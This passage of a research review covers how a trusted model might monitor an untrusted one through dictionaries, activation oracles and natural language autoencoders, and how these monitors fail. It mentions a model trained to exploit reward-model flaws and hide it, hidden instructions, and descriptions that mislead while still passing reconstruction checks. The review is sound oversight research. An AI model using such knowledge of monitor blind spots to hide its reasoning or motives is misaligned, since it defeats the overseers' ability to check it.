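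Training and labelling a shared dictionary takes a lot of computation. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three graphics processors to collect the activations for each pair of models, and another day on one processor to train each crosscoder. Describing and checking the features took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. The overseer would have to repeat all of this for a new B, unless they can attach B to an existing dictionary, as Ognev and colleagues do.

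The overseer can at least test whether a shared label holds for both models. With a dictionary that reads one model at a time, the overseer can compute the strength of "French" separately from A's activations and B's, then check how well the label predicts each. Ognev and colleagues did this for their four models and found that a shared description worked about as well as descriptions written for separate SAEs. But they compared only descriptions that had already passed a clarity test.

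Another design would keep A's labelled dictionary fixed as the shared part and train additional features only for B. The shared labels would still depend only on A, and the added features would cover whatever A's dictionary failed to explain. None of these studies tests this combination. One weakness is that A's dictionary is incomplete, so a concept that A represents but its dictionary lacks would end up among B's added features. The overseer would have to check A's activations directly to find out that the concept was not new.

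## Can a trusted language model describe another model's activations in words?

A verbalizer describes an activation directly in words, so nobody has to label numbered features first. Before using the trusted model this way, an overseer needs to know how accurately a language model can describe activations, and how much accuracy it loses when the activations come from a different model. Researchers have studied the first question much more than the second.

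### Feeding an activation to a language model

A language model normally looks up a vector for each token of the prompt, but a researcher can replace any of these vectors with another of the same length. The prompt might read "Layer 18: ? Is this text in French?", with an activation replacing the vector for the first question mark. The model then processes the activation as it would a token's vector and writes an answer.

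Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activation $v$ after the model's second layer, by adding it to the vector $h$ that the model has computed at the placeholder:

$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction rescales the activation to length one, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ gives it the same length as the vector already there. A very long activation from Gemma would therefore have no more weight than a much shorter one from Qwen. The model receives only the activation's direction, so any information in its length is lost.

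Other researchers replace the placeholder's vector before the first layer and multiply the activation by a fixed number. The choice of number matters, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried five values between 1 and 50 in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* to get the best descriptions from an untrained model. If the activations of the *target* (the model that produced them) have a different number of dimensions from the verbalizer's, a learned projection has to convert them first. This projection is the same kind of map as a stitch, but researchers often train it together with the verbalizer instead of fitting it to paired activations.

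### Training on questions with known answers

Karvonen and colleagues train their activation oracles, verbalizers that answer questions, on about a million examples with answers known from the text. In some, the target follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle describes how the assistant behaves. In others, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, such as whether a film review is positive. In the remaining 600,000 or so, it predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Researchers can generate these last examples from any text without labeling it. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, and for Qwen3-8B it takes about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

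Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could find information that was not in the text. Another team had fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the earlier method. The oracles' training data had included no activations from fine-tuned models. However, their answers are often wrong, and they rarely express doubt because they are not trained to.

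### Training on rebuilding the activation

Researchers can only write training questions about things they already know how to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this limit by training two language models together. The verbalizer $V$ writes a description of an activation, and the *reconstructor* $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the squared error:

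$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\|h-R(V(h))\big\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its discrete word choices. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective does not require readable language, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers therefore start with a warm-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and guesses which features a language model would use to predict the next token, and the verbalizer learns to write such guesses from the activation. After the warm-up, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into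 French lowers the figure only slightly, so the two models do not seem to have developed a private code.

Anthropic already uses these autoencoders to audit its models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the response language well before the model used it, often before the text gave any plausible clue. This led the researchers to search for and find faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response in the original language.

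The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. An overseer would have to choose which activations to examine.

### When the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both usually start as copies of the model whose activations they describe. A copy doesn't need a map from that model's activations to its own, but a copy of the untrusted model B might conceal the same things B does.

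Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may be honest even if its target is not, because training rewards it for describing the activation completely. Their audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 supports this. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit known flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The verbalizer started as a copy of this model, but its descriptions still mentioned the flaws and sometimes named the study. AI agents could use these descriptions to identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data.

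The result is encouraging but has two weaknesses. The model had learned to hide its motive from users, which is different from learning to mislead a verbalizer built from it. The verbalizer also started with the same weights, so it already contained knowledge of the Oxford study, and some of what it said about the study may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations.

When B is a fine-tuned version of A, the overseer can start the verbalizer from A instead. Karvonen and colleagues did this in the secret-word test, where the oracle came from the original Gemma and the targets were modified copies of it. This is the best-supported case of one model describing another, though the two models are almost the same.

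An oracle can also describe the difference between the two versions' activations on the same text. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on six models fine-tuned to give bad advice in one area, such as finance. The oracle's descriptions helped an auditing agent identify the area about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to autoencoders, using a verbalizer trained only on the original model's activations.

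### Describing an unrelated model

Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Each model learned to write the existing label of a Llama SAE feature when given the feature's direction. They then tested the models on features held out of training and on full activations. For full activations, another language model used each description to predict how strongly various texts would match the activation's direction. The score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

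| Method | Agreement with labels of held-out features | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B describes itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection starts at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copy the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

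Qwen and the larger Llama did fairly well on single features, which they had trained on. On full activations, both did worse than copying the label of the most similar feature. An overseer could not copy labels this way for B, because doing so requires a labelled dictionary for the target. The trained verbalizers have the same problem, since they learned from the target's labelled features.

The score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the projection was first fitted as an ordinary stitch, to turn the 8B model's activations into estimates of the 70B model's. This suggests that much of the loss comes from a poor projection and not from the larger model's inability to describe activations. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 49.3, almost as high as the target itself. All the verbalizers were at least as large as the target, but an overseer needs a small model to describe a large one.

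*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger drop between model families. The test used simple factual questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations, such as which currency a country uses. When Llama described its own activations, it answered between 41 and 84 percent correctly, depending on the topic. Ministral-8B, trained to describe Llama's activations, answered between 0 and 20 percent correctly.

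*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) got better results with a more powerful map. Its *adapter* turns one activation into several vectors, which the verbalizer processes as if they were words. The first stage of training freezes the verbalizer and trains the adapter to make it reproduce the text leading up to the activation. The second stage trains the adapter and a small set of weights added to the verbalizer to answer questions about the text. The main verbalizer was Qwen3-4B, and no text was longer than 64 tokens.

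| Target | Verbalizer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, trained on its own activations, with a new adapter | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order, and BERTScore measures how similar their meanings are. A perfect match scores 1 on both. Qwen3-4B described Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did, and it scored even higher when describing the activations of a model more than eight times its size.

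All these scores are low in absolute terms, including those for a model's descriptions of itself, so nearly matching those descriptions is a weak result. The scores are low partly because the measures give little credit to a correct answer in different words. But the paper also lists retrieving facts and summarising the text as weaknesses.

The third row is closest to what an overseer would do. Qwen3-4B first learned to answer questions about its own activations. The researchers then froze it and trained only a new adapter for Llama, which lowered the scores slightly. An overseer could train and test A once, then fit a new adapter for each B. But the adapter has about 241 million adjustable numbers, and each layer of each target needs its own. Because the adapter is so flexible, its success is little evidence of how B represents things, especially since it is first trained to recover the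 text and all the test questions are about the text. The results show that a small model can recover some of a passage's content from one activation of a much larger model, but not that it can describe what the larger model is planning.

A small exploratory experiment from June 2026 instead used an ordinary ridge map to translate 45 SAE features from Qwen2.5-7B into the activation space of Gemma-3-27B, then gave them to a verbalizer trained on Gemma. The descriptions were closer to those Qwen's own verbalizer gave for the same features than to those it gave for other features. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.16, or 0.21 when the researcher mixed each feature with an average Gemma activation. The meaning sometimes shifted. For example, a feature for food and recipes became one for preparing mushrooms. The experiment covered only one pair of models and 45 features, and it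 didn't check whether either verbalizer's descriptions were correct, so the result is only a reason to try the method on a larger scale. It also used the larger model to describe the smaller one, while an overseer needs the reverse.

### Recovering the text instead of reading the model

More than half of an activation oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens. It can therefore answer many questions by reconstructing the text from the activations and inferring the answer from that text, which researchers call *text inversion*. For example, if the passage has just mentioned Roquefort and the oracle answers that B is thinking about French cheese, the overseer may learn nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the passage.

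Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed that text inversion is enough to do well on a common test. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama that did not see the activations. On four of the six topics, this copy did at least as well as a verbalizer that read the activations directly. It answered 82 percent of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for the verbalizer.

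*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public Qwen3 oracles on three tasks where nearby text was no help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three. One task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. Another task was to recognise when a model had changed its answer to suit the user without mentioning the user in its reasoning. The oracle's AUROC on this task was 0.60, measured on only 20 prompts.

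The third task used puzzles with a necessary fact missing. The researchers found phrases that appeared word for word in the model's reasoning about both the complete and incomplete versions of a puzzle. An oracle that used more than the words should have responded differently to the two versions, but the oracle tested gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

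The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the point being read. Text inversion less easily explains another result, in which the oracle detected a steering vector for talking like a pirate at a strength too low to visibly change the model's writing.

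*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes much of the near-chance performance to calibration. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides differences in how much higher they score "No" than "Yes". On one sycophancy test, the original oracle's answers were right 50 percent of the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Calibration may not explain the earlier sycophancy result of 0.60, which was already an AUROC. The two tests used different tasks, and the earlier one had too few prompts for a firm comparison.

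### Answering from the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can answer a question correctly without using the activation. To test where the answers come from, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned target models on facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes that the names suggested, and in another, the researchers shuffled the facts between people. The verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched the shuffled facts that the target had learned.

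When the people and the answers were both made up, the verbalizers scored zero on every question. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer was taught the made-up facts and the target was not. A faithful verbalizer should still have scored zero, since the target didn't know the answers. But a trained verbalizer attributed its own knowledge to the target, giving the "correct" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the type of fact.

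Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training improves oracles. They fine-tuned target models on shuffled facts about 100 invented people, then read the targets' activations with oracles built from the original models, which had never seen those facts. The oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for untrained models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. Most of the oracles' answers were wrong, but they must have got some of the facts from the activations.

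*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* could not determine whether an oracle's claims about what a model was hiding on censored topics came from the activations or from the oracle's own memory. Qwen3 avoids or misrepresents subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests even when it knows the facts, and an oracle built from Qwen3 has learned the same facts. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more without any activations than with them. The training that turned Qwen3 into an oracle had apparently loosened its censorship.

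Building the verbalizer from A would not remove this problem, because A has its own knowledge. The verbalizer might even fill gaps in B's activations with what A would have represented. The overseer can test for this by asking the same question with no activation, or with one from an unrelated passage. If the answer stays the same, it is not evidence about B. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends the test with no activation, among other checks, for every future evaluation.

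### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

The reconstructor gives an autoencoder a check that an oracle lacks, but false descriptions can pass it. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "Italian" for French passages and "French" for Italian ones. The reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild every activation correctly, even though the descriptions mislead a human reader every time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it is accurate.

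In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, starting an autoencoder's training with false descriptions barely reduced how well it reconstructed activations. Researchers repeated Anthropic's procedure but told Claude to write false statements for the warm-up. After the full training, this autoencoder explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for one with a normal warm-up, even though Claude judged 99.3 percent of its statements implausible given the text. The normal autoencoder was also unreliable, as its share of plausible statements fell from 21 percent after the warm-up to 7.6 percent at the end of training.

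The false descriptions still usually included the correct last token, and that may be enough for a good reconstruction. Another autoencoder, warmed up on only the part of each description about the last token, explained 67 percent of the variance. The rest of a description can therefore be mostly wrong without affecting the score much.

The same researchers also added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm-up. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it used some of the limited space and was the same for every activation. A false statement that varies with the activation can survive, because the reconstructor can still extract information from it.

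The model in these experiments was small and fairly old, and the researchers used a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. The text supported 64 percent of its claims about themes, 28 percent of those about particular people or things, and 24 percent of those about details. Yet its reconstruction score was 61 percent of the variance explained, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder, so an overseer cannot use this score to decide which autoencoder to believe.

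Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these errors and recommend relying on themes more than details, especially themes that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also judges each claim separately, since one description can contain both true and false claims. These checks are most useful for choosing which claims to investigate. In the Russian example, the descriptions suggested the explanation, which the faulty training data then confirmed.

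### Better training

Bauer and colleagues improved activation oracles mainly by changing the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose a point at which to split the target's written reasoning, then write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. The researchers also trained on the target's own writing, used activations from five neighbouring layers, and inserted them at greater strength. The average score on their tests, where 0 means chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The researchers call the gain in capability marginal, but they found the new oracles much easier to use because the answers were more specific and followed instructions better.

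The new oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. In a secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent, but left only 19.4 percent of the cases. Agreement would not help if the verbalizer's own knowledge led it to the same wrong answer every time.

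Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on narrow tasks, where the oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. A verbalizer is therefore most useful when the overseer doesn't know what to look for or has no labelled examples.

Researchers disagree about whether training autoencoders for longer makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Lek, Xia and colleagues attribute these details to rewarding the verbalizer for how well its description predicts a single activation. Two descriptions can fit quite different ranges of activations and still get the same reward if the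 average activation and the typical error are the same. A training signal that accounts for the whole range slowed the growth of unsupported details in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models while keeping the gains in usefulness.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) changes both the input and the reward. Its verbalizer for Qwen3-8B receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens. In a short final training phase, another language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Using the extra reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, which also reduces the number of false claims but makes the descriptions less informative.

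Bazzani and Mossing also found that a better reconstruction can come with a less useful description. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at naming the method the model had used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that information such as the method may contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so other content gradually replaces it in the descriptions.

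The reward for true claims has a similar limitation. The judge can check claims about a passage against the passage, and claims about what comes next against sample continuations. It is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it cannot check, including those about the model's inner state. These claims matter most to an overseer, and the new reward does not directly make them more accurate.

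## What happens to a concept that the trusted model does not have?

A dictionary reading can include only the features in that dictionary, and training can reward a verbalizer only for claims that someone can check. These limits matter most when B represents something that A does not. The theory of natural latents is little help here, because it guarantees that A's concepts can be recovered from B's state but not that B's state can be recovered from A's concepts. The readings may also not show that anything is missing.

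### Four ways to fail

In the earlier small example, A has two dimensions and B has three. A's first number measures how French a passage is, and its second measures how much the passage is about food. B's first two numbers measure the same things, and its third tracks counterfeit goods, for which A has no feature. The down-map passes on B's first two numbers unchanged, and the "French" feature subtracts 0.5 from A's first number and sets negative results to zero.

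An English passage about fake watches gives B the activation $(0,0,3)$. If the third row of the down-map is $(p,0)$, the French feature reads

$$\max(0,\;3p-0.5)$$

With $p=0$, the map discards the concept, a failure called *silence*. The French feature and any feature for food read 0, and the whole activation, of length 3, stays unexplained. With $p=0.5$, the down-map produces $(1.5,0)$ and the French feature reads 1.0, although the passage contains no French. Any $p$ above one sixth causes this second failure, called a *misreading*.

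The shape of the region where a feature fires makes misreadings easy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that an SAE feature of this kind fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, no matter how far from it. A feature can separate French from everything else in the test data and still cover a large area that contains no test examples. If one of B's unfamiliar concepts lands in that area, it gets the label "French".

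*Blurring* happens when several of B's concepts map to the same concept in A. Suppose B's first number stands for formal French and its third for informal French, and the down-map sends both to A's first number at full strength. The activations $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$ then both give a reading of 1.5. The label is correct but too coarse to distinguish formal from informal French. Blurring would be worse for an overseer if B separated lies told by a character in a story from lies told to the user, while A had only one feature for deception.

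Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples, and they offer a way to measure blurring when the overseer can already give such examples. For informal French, the overseer collects examples, finds every feature that fires on all of them, and then finds every passage on which all those features fire. These passages form the smallest set containing the examples that the dictionary can pick out by requiring features to fire together. If the set also contains formal letters, the dictionary does not distinguish them from informal French.

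In the remaining failure, the two models *share a concept but use it differently*. The text is French, B's activation is $(2,0,0)$, and the feature correctly reads 1.5. But B's later layers treat French as a sign that the user lives outside the United States, which changes B's legal advice. The activation at this layer contains nothing unfamiliar, so a better map or dictionary for the layer would not help. The overseer would have to change the French component and see how B's answers change.

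### How the fitting text chooses the failure

The value of $p$ depends on the text the overseer uses to fit the map. If that text never mentions counterfeits, B's third number never varies, so the third row has no effect on the error. A ridge penalty then sets the row to exactly zero, and the map gives no signal. Gradient descent without a penalty never changes the row, so $p$ keeps its random starting value. If that value were 0.2, the passage about watches would read 0.1 for French, a faint signal that comes only from the starting weights.

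Misreading happens when two concepts occur together. Suppose all the French passages in the fitting text came from customs notices about counterfeit goods, so that B's first and third numbers are always equal. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict A's French number perfectly. The ridge penalty is smallest when the weight is split evenly, which gives $p=0.5$. The map is still perfect on further customs notices, but it reads the English passage about watches as French. It also reads ordinary French too weakly, giving 0.5 instead of 1.5 for the activation $(2,0,0)$.

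A few counterexamples may not be enough to fix this. If the fitting text also contains $N$ tokens of French without counterfeits, each with the activation $(2,0,0)$, and the customs notices are plentiful, the third row becomes approximately

$$p=\frac{\lambda}{4N+2\lambda}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda=1{,}000$, 100 such tokens lower $p$ only from 0.5 to 0.42, and the passage about watches still gives a reading of 0.75. With 10,000 tokens, $p$ falls to 0.02 and the false reading disappears. The overseer can add such text only for pairs of concepts that someone has thought of separating.

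The dictionary has the same weakness as the map. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training activations, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. So A could represent French and customs notices separately while its dictionary has a single entry for both.

### Concepts outside human chess

Chess is a good place to study whether capable models have concepts that a less capable reader lacks, which is partly an empirical question. People have written about the game for centuries, and the best programs play far better than any person. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

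Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that regressions on the network's activations can accurately recover many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that are unfamiliar to humans. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857. In another, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The human positions were slightly more varied as inputs, so the positions did not explain the difference.

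To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search, which explores possible continuations of a game. They looked for a direction $v$ along which the activations $z_t^+$ of the preferred continuation always lie at least as far out as those of an inferior one:

$$\min_v\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every move } t$$

Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps most entries at zero, and nobody has to name a concept beforehand.

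Many of these directions apply to only one position or represent something people already know, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether a direction was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the direction and checked whether it improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then scored how much better $v$ can be rebuilt from directions found in AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$, than from those found in human games, $u_i^h$:

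$$\min_\beta\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^k\beta_iu_i^h\Big\|^2-\min_\gamma\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^k\gamma_iu_i^a\Big\|^2$$

A direction had to score above zero for every number $k$ of directions tried, which removed another 27.1 percent.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

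| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They note that the sample was small and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though such players already do that routinely.

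The puzzles suggest that the unfamiliar part is often a new use of known ideas. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better position. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, and a reader with features for each could have detected both but missed the plan that combined them.

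The novelty score also compares only the games people play with the games AlphaZero plays, because both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's own activations. This is narrower than measuring what humans lack, since the score doesn't compare human thought with AlphaZero's.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers. If language models behave the same way, the overseer may read familiar concepts in B's early layers and miss much of what drives its output. They may not, because language models learn first from human text and AlphaZero did not, so the gap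 between two language models could be much smaller than the gap between AlphaZero and a grandmaster.

### Translating what B knows or guessing what A would believe

Even when A has the right concept, a reader can learn to report the wrong thing about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined vault that guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. A second network, the *reporter*, has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

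Two very different reporters would get every training question right. A *direct translator* expresses in human terms what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, for example because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Nobody has reliable labels for those cases. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

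Translation is hard because of what Christiano and colleagues call an *ontology mismatch*. For example, the predictor may model the world in terms of atoms and have no single variable for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messier mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are not recognisable abstractions. They look for ways to make training produce the translator, and for each one they describe a case in which it could still produce the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later added another such case.

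| Proposed remedy | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | A translator for a very large predictor may need a longer description than a simulated person does |
| Penalise computing time | The training questions may be easy enough that simulating a person takes little time |
| Penalise using what the predictor computes last | What a person will believe may be settled before the truth is, as when a thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal |
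| Reward answers that depend more on the predictor's state | The reporter can use that state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video |

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one consistent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They do not argue that training usually produces simulators, and they consider the penalty on computing time a promising direction.

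A fixed down-map has a similar problem, because the overseer fits it to predict what A represents. Suppose B represents both whether a statement is true and whether it would sound true to a poorly informed reader, while A represents only the second. The two agree on 98 percent of the fitting text. With enough data, the regression puts all its weight on "sounds true", because that also matches A on the other 2 percent. The overseer then sees only what A would have represented about the statement.

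However, a linear map can do this only if B already represents "sounds true" along some direction, because the map cannot compute A's opinion from the passage itself. If B has no such direction, the map has to rely on the number for truth, and its readings will differ from A's on the 2 percent of text where A is wrong, which is what the overseer wants. Sadeghi and Becker say of their own maps that a carried direction can work only to the extent that the map lines up the two models' encodings of the concept. To check which case applies, the overseer can collect statements that A gets wrong and B gets right, and see whether the reading matches A's answer or the truth. The probe that predicted correct answers better on a 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the small model it came from is a hopeful sign, although that experiment used relative representations, not a fitted map.

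A trained verbalizer is much more vulnerable to text inversion, because it has enough capacity to reconstruct the passage from the activation and then answer as A would after reading it. This closely resembles the human simulator. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments cannot distinguish the verbalizer's knowledge from that of the model it monitors, because both start from the same base model.

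The tests with shuffled facts about invented people are a partial answer. They resemble an early proposal by Christiano and colleagues, in which the person who secretly operates the vault supplies the labels, because the operator knows things an observer would miss. They objected that a simulator could learn to reason as well as the best possible observer. This objection applies less to shuffled facts, since no observer could infer from the text which food an invented person likes. But the overseer can plant only facts that people can state, so success does not show that the verbalizer can translate concepts that people cannot state.

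*ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, a reply to the 2021 report, proposes changing the untrusted model itself by forcing the predictor to make its predictions through human concepts. A simulator would then lose information the predictor needs, and the predictions would get worse. The equivalent here is to send B's activations through A's space during normal use. The stitching results give a rough idea of how much worse B's predictions would get. Without any retraining of B, a round trip through Gemma-2-2B's space left the 9B model predicting worse than the 2B model does alone.

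Others have aimed for methods that usually work, without a worst-case guarantee. The post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study to this approach and cites Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods for finding concepts should scale to superhuman systems. Such methods do not need people to label the answers, which removes one reason why training might favour a simulator.

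### Alarms on the unexplained part

In the case of silence, the reconstruction is zero, so the remainder (the activation minus its reconstruction) has length 3. The overseer could raise an alarm whenever the remainder is unusually long, even without knowing what it contains.

A misreading weakens this alarm. An up-map fitted on the customs notices also captures the correlation between French and counterfeits, so it sends A's French number to both B's first and third numbers. The false reading of 1.0 rebuilds the activation as $(1,0,1)$. The remainder is $(-1,0,2)$, with a length of about 2.2 instead of 3. For customs notices where B's activation is $(3,0,3)$, the remainder has a length of only about 0.7, so the alarm would still work in this example, but the ordinary remainder is much larger with real dictionaries.

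SAEs always leave part of an activation unexplained, even on the model that produced their training data. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error. The other half, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features. Engels and colleagues think it contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable half does, in which case a bigger dictionary would not remove it.

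They also found that a linear probe on the activation predicted between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in the remainder's squared length, which could make the alarm more sensitive. Suppose B's activations typically have a squared length of 100, of which the dictionary misses 42, with a standard deviation of 10 from token to token. An unfamiliar concept of strength 3, perpendicular to everything else, raises the missed part from 42 to 51, which is less than one standard deviation. If the overseer first subtracts the predicted size, and the prediction accounts for 90 percent of the variance, the standard deviation falls to about 3.2, and the same increase is almost three standard deviations. Nobody has shown that the remainders of transferred dictionaries are as predictable.

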